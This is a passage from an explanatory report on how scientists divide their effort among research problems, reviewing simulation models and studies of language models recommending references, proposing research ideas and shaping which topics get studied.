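### How cautious laboratories can take over

Even if everyone agreed on the best mixture of cautious and risky research, a community might not be able to maintain it. In O'Connor's simulation, described at the start of this report, cautious laboratories tend to take over if success at risky research is hard to pass on.

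If students do inherit their adviser's success rate, risky laboratories can spread even when the average one does much worse than a cautious laboratory. In one of O'Connor's settings, a successful risky project earns 7 units of credit, and risky laboratories succeed between zero and 18 per cent of the time, with an average of about 5 per cent. The average risky laboratory therefore earns about 0.36 units per round, less than half of a cautious laboratory's 0.8, but the best few earn up to 1.26 and place the most students.

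For the same reason, fiercer competition for jobs favours risk-takers in the simulation. If only the very best laboratories place students in jobs, steady but unspectacular ones can't reproduce. This conflicts with the common view that competition makes scientists cautious, which Jon Lorsch and other life scientists expressed about biomedicine.

Their view may still be right about real careers. As O'Connor acknowledges, the simulation leaves out young scientists' need to publish quickly to get a job. A laboratory in the model can wait many rounds for a big success, which someone on a three-year contract can't do. The result does show that competition among established laboratories and competition among their junior staff could have opposite effects, so funders should treat them as separate problems.

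### Applying the models to real fields

Like O'Connor's simulation, the other models show only how something could happen. They refute both the argument that a community of rational scientists must be dividing its effort well and the argument that scientists who chase credit must be dividing it badly.

These models can also help identify what people need to know to settle a dispute. Critics of the amyloid hypothesis might point out that companies ran far more trials of amyloid treatments than of tau treatments. In Kitcher's model, whether that was a mistake depends on how likely each target was to work and how quickly extra trials improved the chance of success. Someone could defend the imbalance if they thought amyloid was clearly the better target and each trial had a tiny chance of success, but not if they thought the hundredth amyloid trial added almost nothing. Researchers could estimate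 how quickly extra trials help by studying how many it took to get a first successful drug for other diseases. It would be much harder to estimate, without hindsight, how likely amyloid had seemed to work in, say, 2005.

Human genes need a slightly different calculation because, unlike rival theories, many genes can matter at once. Suppose one gene is five times as important as another, and each new paper on a gene reveals 1 per cent of what remains to be learned about it. The next paper on each is equally valuable when the more important gene has about 160 more papers (ln 5 / 0.01). If the less important gene has 20 papers, the more important one should have about 180, or nine times as many. But if each paper reveals 10 per cent of what remains, the more important gene should have only about 15 more, or 35 in all, and a much larger gap would be hard to justify.

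The calculation also assumes that a gene's importance is known before anyone studies it. Biologists may need several papers to find out whether one of the least studied genes matters, which would be a reason to spread the first few papers more widely than the calculation suggests.

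## Language models recommending references: do they favour papers already famous?

In the philosophers' models, scientists learn about promising work from one another. Many scientists now also ask language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text) what to read and cite. If the answers favour already famous papers, they could strengthen the Matthew effect and draw even more scientists to popular questions.

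### Why a model might favour famous papers

A language model learns by predicting the next word in its training text. A paper with 5,000 citations appears in 5,000 reference lists, and probably in textbooks and lecture notes, whereas a paper with 20 citations appears in 20. The model is therefore trained far more often to reproduce the famous paper's title and connect it with a topic.

That would explain why a model repeats scientists' preferences, but not why it would exaggerate them. If 60 per cent of scientists who make a certain claim cite paper A for it and 40 per cent cite the less famous paper B, a model that picked between them in the same proportions would have the same bias as the scientists. A model that always gave the most likely answer would exaggerate that bias by citing A every time.

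Poor memorisation could have a similar effect. If a model has learned too little about an obscure paper to give its title, it will probably name a better-known paper or invent one.

### Filling in missing references

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 166 machine-learning papers with 3,066 references between them. The papers first appeared online after OpenAI's GPT-4 had finished training, so it couldn't have memorised their reference lists. The researchers gave GPT-4 each paper's abstract and introduction, with numbers in place of the references, and asked it to suggest a reference for each number. It had no search tool, so it had to rely on memory.

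About 64 per cent of the suggestions were real papers. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the references the authors had used. GPT-4's suggestions were somewhat older, and older papers have had longer to collect citations, but the gap remained when the researchers compared papers from the same period. It also remained after they accounted for title length, number of authors and place of publication. Two later models, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, gave similar results, although the 166 papers may have been in their training data.

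Invented papers have no citations, so the comparison covers only the suggested papers that exist. This could make a model look more biased than it is, because the real suggestions tended to come where the authors had also cited something well known. However, when Algaba and colleagues compared each real suggestion with the reference it replaced, the median citation count was still 1,257 higher for the suggestions.

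Only about 7 per cent of the suggestions exactly matched the missing reference, but several papers can often support the same sentence. About 17 per cent of the suggestions appeared somewhere in the paper's reference list.

### The same bias in other fields

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They sampled 10,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021 in leading journals in the sciences, social sciences and humanities. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked it for as many references as the paper contained, 274,951 in all.

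Between 40 and 50 per cent of the references GPT-4o suggested existed. Of these, about 90 per cent were among the most cited tenth of papers in their field and year, and over 60 per cent were among the most cited 1 per cent. The authors' own references fell into that top 1 per cent less than half as often. Scientists also favour famous papers, but GPT-4o favoured them much more. Its real suggestions had a higher median citation count than the authors' references in every field.

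The researchers again checked whether GPT-4o looked biased only because it remembered famous papers best. If a paper had 30 references and 12 of GPT-4o's suggestions were real, they compared those 12 with the paper's own 12 most cited references. GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations. This is a demanding check because it leaves out the paper's less cited references.

GPT-4o's suggestions were also relevant. Algaba and colleagues used software that scores how close two texts are in meaning to compare the suggested titles with each paper's title and abstract. The suggestions were about as close as the paper's own references, and much closer than references from a random paper in the same field. So GPT-4o wasn't just listing the field's most famous papers. But about 29 per cent of the suggested references that exist came up for more than one paper.

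A list of famous, relevant papers is a good place for a newcomer to start, but it is much less useful to a specialist, who already knows them and wants to find what she has missed.

### Newer models

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 1,746 papers about natural language processing. They removed one sentence at a time and asked the model to write a replacement with the same number of references. Another AI system then judged whether each sentence used the cited work as support, criticised it or contrasted it with the paper's own work, or only mentioned it.

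The papers the models cited typically had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the authors had cited for the same purpose. The gap was largest when a sentence used earlier work as support. It was much smaller when a sentence criticised earlier work or contrasted it with the authors' own, and in those cases two of the models chose less-cited papers than the authors had.

These figures may overstate the bias. About 30 per cent of GPT-5.1's suggestions matched no record in the researchers' database, so the researchers left them out of the comparison. An AI system with web search checked 100 of these and identified 72 as real papers, most with garbled titles. If that sample is typical, about a fifth of all GPT-5.1's suggestions were real papers excluded this way. They may well have been less famous than the rest, since the model reproduced their titles less accurately. The researchers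 also ran the models in a setting that favours the most likely next word, which could exaggerate the bias as described above.

The models recommended famous papers more often than scientists cited them, but they were less likely to recommend papers by the scientists themselves or their direct collaborators. Such papers made up between 7 and 10 per cent of the scientists' citations, compared with 0.5 to 1.6 per cent of the models'.

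### Choosing among papers the model can see

A model with a search tool can query a database or the web and pick papers from the results, instead of relying on what it learned in training. It could recommend a paper from last week that nobody has cited. But the search engine may rank highly cited papers first, and the model may still favour some results over others.

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the last of these steps by itself. They took 120 real papers on knowledge distillation (training a small AI model to imitate a larger one), each with between 50 and 500 citations. In each of 120 tasks, a model saw 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and wrote a short review or position piece that could cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the author names, assigned the years at random, and hid the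 citation counts and where the papers were published.

The researchers tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If a model had picked at random, its twelve most cited papers would have received 15.6 per cent of its citations. The actual share was between 23.3 and 30.2 per cent, depending on the model. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper had come up in about 30 tasks. A model picking at random would cite a paper about a third of the times it appeared, so the chance of it missing a given paper all 30 times is (2/3)³⁰, or about one in 200,000.

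The models largely agreed on which papers to cite. The average correlation between two models' preferences was 0.65, and models from different companies agreed nearly as much as models from the same company. Consulting several companies' models therefore adds little variety. Alemohammad and colleagues combined the choices of all eleven models with equal weight, which removed only 28 per cent of the excess concentration.

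The models' agreement seems to be based on the papers' content. When the researchers moved titles and abstracts to different records, GPT-5 mini's preferences moved with the text. Its preferences also hardly changed when other models reworded all the titles and abstracts. The models generally favoured papers on the core methods of knowledge distillation over papers that applied it to particular tasks.

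This isn't evidence that the models favour papers because they are famous. The models couldn't see citation counts, and the researchers had excluded both the obscure papers and the classics. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models absorbed other people's citing habits in training or simply chose papers whose abstracts seemed to belong in a review.

They argue that the shared preference is more than ordinary relevance, because eight human experts didn't show it. The experts completed 53 of the same tasks, and their choices were about as spread out as random ones. I find this comparison less convincing than the rest of the study. One expert did 41 of the 53 tasks, and the experts' choices in one half of the tasks didn't predict their choices in the other half. People who choose that inconsistently are a poor standard of relevance. It also seems sensible for a short review of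 a whole topic to cite a paper on a core method before one on a narrower problem, such as detecting objects in 3D.

But the agreement would matter even if every choice were sensible. If 1,000 scientists each ask a colleague for ten good papers, they will get many different papers because their colleagues' tastes differ. If they all ask models that favour the same papers, they will keep getting those papers and rarely see others. This would look like herding, even though no scientist had copied another.

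The study can't show whether search tools reduce the bias towards famous papers, because the researchers gave the models the papers directly. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search in one test, but they used that test to measure tone. With or without search, the model criticised earlier work much less often than the authors had. Liu and colleagues didn't report whether search led the model to less famous papers.

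### What scientists who use these tools read and cite

The best counter-evidence comes from what scientists have read and cited. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used records of 246 million views and downloads from the preprint server arXiv, which show whether a reader arrived from Bing or Google. Microsoft added GPT-4-based AI chat to Bing in February 2023, and the researchers compared how reading changed after that date among visitors from each search engine.

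Visitors from Bing opened books at a 26.3 per cent higher rate than visitors from Google. The median age of the documents they opened fell by 0.18 years, and these documents had fewer citations than before. One would expect the opposite if AI search sent everyone to the classics. But the comparison covers all visitors from Bing, many of whom may have used the ordinary search.

Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at what scientists cited in their own papers. They dated an author's adoption of a language model to the first abstract whose wording resembled AI-written text, then compared adopters with similar authors who hadn't adopted one. After adoption, authors were 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books. The works they cited were 0.379 years younger on average and had 2.34 per cent less citation impact. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*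 (2026), the team counted only citations it could confirm as real, so invented references can't explain the result.

The last figure is weak evidence of a preference for less popular work, because younger papers have had less time to collect citations. A five-year-old paper that gained citations at a steady rate would have had about 7.6 per cent fewer 0.379 years earlier, so the difference in age could account for the whole drop. Still, adopters didn't move towards more famous papers, although the tests of models working from memory might lead one to expect that they would.

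An author whose abstract shows signs of AI writing may have used a model only to improve her English and chosen every reference herself. Kusumegi and colleagues say they haven't shown cause and effect, and their data end in June 2024, before more advanced research tools came out.

These results are compatible with the experiments, because scientists don't usually let a model choose all their references. Suppose a quarter of a scientist's own references are in the top 1 per cent, and 60 per cent of a model's suggestions are. If she takes three of her 30 references from the model, that share rises only from 25 to 28.5 per cent. Finding a few unfamiliar papers through AI search could easily cancel out the increase. The bias would matter more if she let a model write the whole list from memory.

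### From citing to choosing a problem

A scientist can cite very famous papers and still work on an unusual question. Many biologists who cite the standard paper on measuring protein may be doing this. A model that suggests famous papers as background reading may therefore do little to reduce the variety of research.

A model influences the choice of problem more directly when a scientist asks it what is known in a field so that she can look for gaps. If the answer leaves out obscure papers, she may miss a promising lead or think nobody has worked on a question when somebody has begun to answer it. The kind of work a model recommends could matter as well as how famous it is. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes a study by Tian and colleagues in which models' recommendations tended towards incremental research and away from highly disruptive work.

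A mild preference could also affect problem choice more than it affects citing. When Alemohammad and colleagues ran a pilot without the limit of ten references, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers they were shown, and their choices were no more concentrated than random ones. The preference appeared only when the models had to leave most papers out. A laboratory with hundreds of hits from a genome-wide experiment may have the money to follow up only one or two, so even a slight preference for familiar genes could decide which ones it studies.

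Citations can't show whether a model has such a preference. Researchers could measure it by giving a model pairs of genes with equally strong experimental evidence, asking which one to follow up, then swapping the names and asking again. If the model kept choosing the better-known name, the evidence couldn't be the reason. They would also need to tell the model that antibodies and other tools were available for both genes. Otherwise it might choose the familiar gene for the same practical reasons a sensible biologist would.

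## Language models proposing research ideas: how their range compares with that of scientists

Language models can both recommend papers and propose research ideas. Experts who judged these ideas one at a time rated them as more novel than ideas from other experts. But studies of whole sets of ideas found that the models kept proposing the same few kinds.

### Ideas judged one at a time

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers to write one idea each for a research project on prompting, or finding better ways to instruct language models. Each researcher picked one of seven topics, such as making models' answers more factual. An AI system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated a matching idea on the same topic for each human one. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 researchers scored them from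 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

The AI system's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The study compared the AI system's top-ranked ideas with fairly ordinary ones from researchers. The system wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic and submitted those it ranked highest, whereas 37 of the 49 researchers thought of theirs on the spot. On average, the researchers placed their submissions in about the top 43 per cent of ideas they had worked on in the past. Reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When half of them picked out the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

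In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from the AI system and from humans, and reviewers scored the results. The AI system's ideas lost more points than the human ideas on every measure. Their average score for effectiveness fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while that of the human ideas went from 4.83 to 4.78, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The AI ideas' lead in novelty also shrank, because their score fell by about a point and the human ideas' score hardly changed.

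Si and colleagues also found that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas their AI system generated on each topic were distinct, even though the instructions listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. A person who had to produce 4,000 ideas on one topic would also repeat herself, so testing whether models have a narrower range than scientists requires comparing many scientists' ideas with many of a model's, ideally generated from the same information.

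### Sorting ideas by motive and method

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared ideas from language models with those in 11,683 published papers. About half the papers came from machine-learning conferences and the rest from *Nature Communications*, which covers all the natural sciences. An AI system extracted each paper's main idea and identified the earlier papers that seemed to have shaped it, about six on average. Nine models then each proposed an idea based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers.

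Another model sorted each idea by its motivation and, separately, by its method. The motivation could be a contradiction, a missing explanation, an overly narrow assumption, a lack of evidence, a risk of failure, a shortage of resources, or separate pieces of work that someone could link. The seven kinds of method included synthesis, formal theory, systematic measurement and building a tool.

Suppose the earlier papers describe two drugs for the same infection. One scientist might notice a missing explanation and ask why the first drug fails in some patients. Another might ask whether either drug works in children, because the trials included only adults. A third might point out that the two research groups ignore each other's work and suggest a linking idea that combines their approaches.

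Linking motivated 12.1 per cent of the scientists' ideas and 47.1 to 64.2 per cent of the models' ideas. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1 per cent of the scientists' ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 per cent of the models'.

Chen and colleagues used normalised entropy to measure how evenly each source spread its ideas. If p₁ to p₇ are the shares of ideas in the seven categories, it is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₇ log₂ p₇) / log₂ 7.

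The score is 1 if the ideas are spread evenly across categories and 0 if they all fall in one. A source with half its ideas in one category and the rest spread evenly would score 0.82. For motivations, the scientists scored 0.926 and the models between 0.550 and 0.758. The gap was smaller for methods, where the scientists scored 0.920 and the models between 0.723 and 0.879.

A second measure, total variation distance, is the fraction of a model's ideas that would have to change category for its mixture to match the scientists'. For motivations, it ranged from 0.348 to 0.521.

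Almost all of this distance comes from linking. In the model furthest from the scientists, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, linking was the motivation for 64.2 per cent of ideas. That is 52.1 points more than for the scientists, which accounts for the model's entire distance of 0.521. In the published percentages for the other eight models, the gap in linking also matches the total distance to within a point. So no other motivation was noticeably more common in the models' ideas than in the scientists'.

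Linking doesn't explain quite all of the low entropy. If GPT-OSS-120B had divided its remaining ideas in the same proportions as the scientists, it would have scored about 0.64. It scored 0.550, so its remaining ideas were also more concentrated than the scientists'.

The gap between the models and the scientists was much larger in machine learning, where linking motivated 14 per cent of the scientists' ideas and 59 to 82 per cent of the models'. For the *Nature Communications* papers, linking motivated 10 per cent of the scientists' ideas and 24 to 54 per cent of the models'.

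The models' most common kind of idea wasn't necessarily a bad one. Nearly half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were about linking, yet it scored slightly higher than the scientists on an automatic rating of how precisely each idea identified a problem. A scientist who asked it for one idea might be quite satisfied, and wouldn't know that it had offered other people much the same kind.

### Did the task encourage linking?

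A model asked to produce one idea from six abstracts might look for a way to connect them. The instructions made this more likely by describing the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas" and asking it to synthesise the research gap, so Chen and colleagues tried more neutral wording on two models. The share of linking ideas fell from 50 to 45 per cent for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52 to 55 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Linking became more common in both models when they received summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, and also when they were allowed to reason at length before answering.

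These checks rule out a quirk of wording, but every version still asked for one idea based on a handful of papers. Scientists usually also draw on failed experiments, odd measurements and knowledge of what their laboratory can do, any of which may suggest a question that no abstract would. A useful test would be to give researchers the same abstracts and instructions as the models. If half of their ideas were also about linking, the task would explain most of the difference.

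The scientists' ideas, unlike the models', had also been through selection. Chen and colleagues counted whatever each model proposed in its single answer, whereas the human ideas had survived the scientist's own doubts, colleagues' criticism, experiments and peer review. "Combine these two methods" is among the easiest ideas to have, and scientists may have it often and usually drop it. If half of their first ideas were about linking, the other kinds would have to be about seven times as likely to reach publication to bring linking's share down to 12 per cent. That would be a strong filter, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation, but it could be a good part of it.

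Projects also change as researchers work on them. Chen and colleagues found that scientists' ideas more often replaced a specific component of an existing method, while the models' ideas more often "integrated" things. A researcher may well discover which component to replace only after months of trying something vaguer. The 49 unpublished ideas that Si and colleagues collected would make a fairer comparison in this respect, and somebody could sort them into the same categories with little effort.

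### Comparing proposals with the next year's papers

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared language models' research proposals with the papers scientists went on to publish. They chose four areas of AI research: machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research, and "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will change. For each area, six models searched a collection of papers published up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals with references. Together they wrote more than 90,000. The later papers used for comparison came from the first eight months of 2026 and numbered between 1,136 and 5,188 per area.

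One measure, citation matching, compares two reference lists by dividing the number of works they share by the number of distinct works across both. If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 works and share five, the score is 5/35, or about 0.14. Zhong and colleagues found the closest paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each paper, then combined the two averages. A model therefore can't score well by writing 300 proposals that all resemble the same few papers.

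Idea matching compares summaries of the abstracts, each divided into type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, software picked the five most similar proposals, and an AI judge decided whether any of them matched the paper on each part. Rarer matches count for more, with each part weighted by −log₂ p, where p is the fraction of human papers that match another human paper on that part. In machine-learning systems, p was 0.28 for problems and 0.04 for approaches, so a matching approach counted about two and a half times as much as a matching problem.

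Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against one another to get a "human level" for each measure. The human level for ideas was only 10.5 to 13.9 per cent, because scientists' papers mostly differ from one another too. The models reached about 26 per cent of the human level on citations and 18 per cent on ideas.

The human level is a demanding standard, partly because each paper had more than a thousand others that it might match, while most sets of proposals contained 300. When Zhong and colleagues had two models write as many proposals as there were papers, matching rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level, so the number of proposals isn't the main reason for the gap. But the scientists also had two advantages that the models lacked. Those publishing in August 2026 could have read papers from that spring, and one laboratory may have published several related papers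 during the year.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models mostly found the directions scientists were pursuing but fell short on concrete approaches. The first finding holds for broad directions. With the most helpful set-up, DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered about 95 per cent of scientists' work in automated research when the comparison used general labels such as "agent benchmarking". It did much worse on specific problems, matching scientists' problems at only 4 to 18 per cent of the human level, depending on the area and set-up. This result is more relevant to problem choice, because scientists working under the same label can be asking very different questions.

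### How varied the proposals were

Zhong and colleagues measured the diversity of ideas by checking how much of each proposal also appeared in similar proposals from the same set. They tested four set-ups, in which a model was given: only the definition of the area; an assigned topic; a map of the area's common tasks and methods with their popularity; or a topic and access to proposals from an earlier round. The table shows three of the models' results for the area of automated research, where 100 per cent would mean that no proposal shared anything with the proposals similar to it.

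| | Area only | Assigned topic | Map of the area | Topic and earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 12.9 | 62.2 | 9.9 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.2 | 55.8 | 22.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.0 | 59.1 | 22.3 | 63.8 |

The 2026 papers scored 87.5. The comparison may understate the human lead, because a document in a larger set is more likely to have a close match.

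Scores also varied by model. Given only the area, K2 Horizon scored 38.4, about three times as high as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But assigning topics made a larger difference than changing the model. The assigned topics were sampled from the existing literature in proportion to how common they were, so most of the variety came from outside the model. When models were given the map, which contained much of the same information, and left to choose for themselves, they kept choosing much the same things.

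DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, often proposed new benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. When it was given only the research area, building a benchmark made up 27 per cent of the methods in its proposals on automated research, against 7 per cent for the scientists. When Chen and colleagues gave the same model a few abstracts, it favoured linking. The kind of idea it favours therefore seems to depend on the task, but it strongly favoured one kind both times.

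The citation results probably overstate the models' range. Zhong and colleagues report that, with an assigned topic, four of the six models cited up to three times as diversely as the scientists. Their measure depends on the number of different works cited divided by the total number of citations, and this ratio tends to fall as a set grows. If ten papers each cite ten works from a pool of 50, the ratio can be as high as 0.5, but with 100 papers it can't exceed 0.05. The sets of human papers were 4 to 17 times as large as the sets of proposals, which gave the models a considerable advantage.

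Using models from several companies added little variety to the papers recommended, and the same may be true of ideas. Chen and colleagues scored how similar in meaning ideas were when they started from the same earlier papers, with 1 meaning identical. Ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average similarity of 0.83 to each other, but only 0.72 and 0.78, respectively, to the scientist's idea. Some of the similarity between the models' ideas may be stylistic, because both models followed the same instructions. However, Zhong and colleagues cite two other studies, by Liwei Jiang's group and by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, that also found ideas to be very similar within and across models.

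Neither Chen's nor Zhong's study included the most capable models available by autumn 2026, and those may not have a wider range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the scientists' mixture of motivations, which suggests that ability helps. But longer reasoning narrowed the range of two other models, and in Zhong's comparison the two oldest models matched more of the scientists' ideas than the four newer ones.

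### Should a model's ideas match those of scientists?

A benchmark that rewards agreement with scientists also rewards their mistakes. Suppose the same test had been run on particle physics, giving a model the literature up to the end of 2015 and comparing its proposals with papers from the following eight months. The model could have scored very well by proposing explanations for the 750 GeV signal, which turned out to be a chance fluctuation. It would have received no credit for suggesting a better question that scientists had neglected. If scientists herd or avoid unfamiliar questions, a model with a perfect score would do the same.

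Zhong and colleagues call matching a test of whether models anticipate a community's choices, and accept that it doesn't measure merit. In their results, Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas of the six models, but expert reviewers gave its proposals by far the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got the highest ratings and was among the worst at matching.

The expert review was also meant to address the objection that unmatched proposals might be good ideas that scientists had overlooked. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. Half of the proposals matched a paper at least on its problem, and the other half matched none. Each document received two reviews, and the table gives average scores on a 0–100 scale.

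| | 2026 papers | Proposals that matched a paper | Proposals that matched none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. The review gives some support for this, but less than they suggest.

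The gap between the proposals and published papers was largest for expected success, but that comparison is unfair to the proposals. Reviewers read each document's abstract, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked, while a proposed method is still untested. The reviewers also recognised 86 per cent of the proposals as AI-generated, and may have marked them down for that reason.

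Comparing the matched and unmatched proposals avoids both problems. The unmatched ones scored 7.6 points lower on expected success but almost the same on contribution and overall rating. If individual scores typically varied by about 25 points, a 7.6-point gap would be only about twice the standard error for groups of this size. There may be a real difference in quality, but it is probably modest, and a few of the unmatched proposals could still be excellent, since averages would not reveal them.

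Reviewers may also share the caution that critics say the benchmark rewards. In Boudreau's grant competition, experts gave the most novel proposals low scores, and nobody knows whether the experts were right. An expert who doubts that an unusual proposal will work makes the same judgement that leads scientists not to try it. Carrying out a random sample of matched and unmatched proposals, as Si and colleagues did with their ideas, would settle the matter. Many of these proposals need only computers, so this would be much cheaper than a similar test in biology.

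### A different bias from the scientists'

Biomedical chemists rarely test new connections, whereas models proposed them about half the time or more. So models do not simply inherit scientists' conservatism from the papers in their training data.

We also can't conclude that the models correct it, because the two studies define a bridge differently. Foster and colleagues counted a link as a new bridge only if no earlier article had made it. For Chen and colleagues, an idea is a bridge if its stated motivation is to connect separate work, so a proposal to combine two popular methods would count even if many papers had already combined them. A chemist might also be the first to test a hormone with an unrelated toxin, but do so because an earlier result puzzled her. Foster and colleagues would count that as a new bridge, while Chen and colleagues would probably classify it under missing explanations.

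The models often connected ideas that were already close to each other. The papers they received had all influenced a single later paper, so a scientist had already brought them together. One of the most typical themes in the models' ideas was "multi-omics integration", or combining large datasets on genes, proteins and other molecules, which many biologists already do.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how much of each document had appeared in earlier literature. In automated research, the weighted share was 10.3 per cent for the scientists' papers and between 4.2 and 6.3 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals. If the model had simply absorbed scientists' preference for familiar work, its share should have been at least as high as theirs. Zhong and colleagues warn that the lower share doesn't make the proposals more original, partly because research groups often continue their own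 earlier projects, which raises the scientists' share.

The scientists in these studies stayed closer to earlier work than the language models did, but differed more from one another. If scientists all took their ideas from the same models, some of that variety could be lost, as it could be if they all relied on the same reading recommendations.

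## AI tools in working science: do they narrow or widen what is studied?

Language models generate a narrower range of ideas than scientists do, but scientists can ignore those ideas. Much of the AI they use has other purposes, such as classifying images, finding patterns in measurements or predicting the shapes of molecules. Large studies of published papers seem to give conflicting results on how such tools affect problem choice. In one, research that used AI covered a narrower range of topics than other research. In another, an AI tool drew biologists towards proteins that few people had studied.

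### Papers that use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, in a sample of 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods as well as using them.

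The researchers trained a language model to recognise AI-using papers from their titles and abstracts. It learned first from papers in eight AI journals and conferences, then from a wider set of journals that seemed to publish mostly AI research. When checked against 1,320 papers labelled by experts, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

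Hao and colleagues use "AI" broadly, and the most common methods in the papers they studied included principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old. Only 4.8 million of the 41.3 million papers date from 2023 or later, when language models were widely available. The researchers found similar patterns in those recent papers but call that analysis preliminary, so their results mostly concern older kinds of AI.

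### How much ground the papers cover

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each title and abstract into 768 numbers. These act as coordinates, and papers with similar content lie close together. The "knowledge extent" of a sample is the distance from its centre, c, to the paper farthest away:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average of all the positions. A larger sample is more likely to include a very unusual paper, so the researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at a time from each field, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

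Knowledge extent is a distance, although Hao and colleagues describe this result as a 4.63 per cent reduction in "the collective volume of scientific topics studied". On a flat map, a circle with a 4.63 per cent shorter radius covers 9 per cent less area, and there is no simple way to convert a distance in 768 dimensions into a number of topics. The measure also depends on the paper farthest from the centre of each sample. If 999 papers lie within 10 units of the centre and one lies 13 units away, the extent is 13, however the other 999 are arranged. A second measure, entropy, is calculated from all the papers and also showed AI research to be more concentrated.

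Neither measure shows that science as a whole has narrowed. Adding AI papers to the literature can't reduce the range of topics it covers unless scientists write them instead of papers on more remote ones.

AI papers also share a method by definition. Their abstracts mention neural networks or classification, which may place them close together whatever their subject, while the other papers use thousands of different methods. Papers that all relied on electron microscopes might also span a narrower range than the rest of science. Measuring the extent of papers that share some other method would show how much of the 4.63 per cent is specific to AI.

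### Lonely crowds

Hao and colleagues also looked at whether papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. Their measure, "follow-on engagement", is the share of possible citations among these papers that occur. Ten papers could make 45 such citations, so if they make nine, engagement is 20 per cent. Engagement was 22 per cent lower for papers citing AI research, which in this example would mean about seven citations instead of nine.

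The researchers interpret this as "lonely crowds", in which many scientists gather around a popular result without building on one another's work. But low engagement can also mean that the citing papers cover different subjects. A malaria researcher and a plant biologist who cite the same method of analysing images have little reason to cite each other. The papers citing a piece of AI research were spread 3.46 per cent more widely around it than the papers citing other work.

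Hao and colleagues offer other evidence that scientists who don't cite each other may duplicate work. Among papers that shared a reference, the closest pairs that didn't cite each other were 76.51 per cent closer than the closest pairs that did. But their sample had about ten times as many pairs that didn't cite each other, and the closest pairs in a larger set will usually be closer. The median pair that didn't cite each other was 18.11 per cent farther apart than the median pair that did.

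The evidence for a stronger Matthew effect is more straightforward. The Gini coefficient for citations was 0.754 among AI papers and 0.690 among others, so citations to AI papers were more concentrated on a few of them.

### What individual scientists gain

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

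These differences greatly exaggerate what a scientist could expect to gain by taking up AI, because someone who writes more papers has more chances to use AI in at least one. If every paper had a 0.75 per cent chance of using it, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53 per cent chance of counting as an AI user, and one with ten papers only a 7 per cent chance.

Hao and colleagues partly dealt with this by matching scientists who had similar records early in their careers. By their tenth year, those who had started using AI in their third year were publishing 9.61 per cent more papers and receiving 24.45 per cent more citations than those who never used it. This difference is still a good reason to use AI, though the adopters may have been more ambitious or better funded in ways that their early records didn't show.

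### Going where the data are

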